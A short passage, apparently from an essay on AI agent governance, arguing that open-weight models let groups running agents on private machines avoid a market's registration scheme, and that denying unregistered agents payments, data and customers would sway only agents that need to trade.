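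Open weights make the market easier to avoid, because somebody who runs agents on private machines doesn't have to register them. The market's operators could refuse unregistered agents access to payments, data and customers. That would be a strong incentive to register for agents that need to trade, but a weak one for a group that already owns the models and tools it needs.
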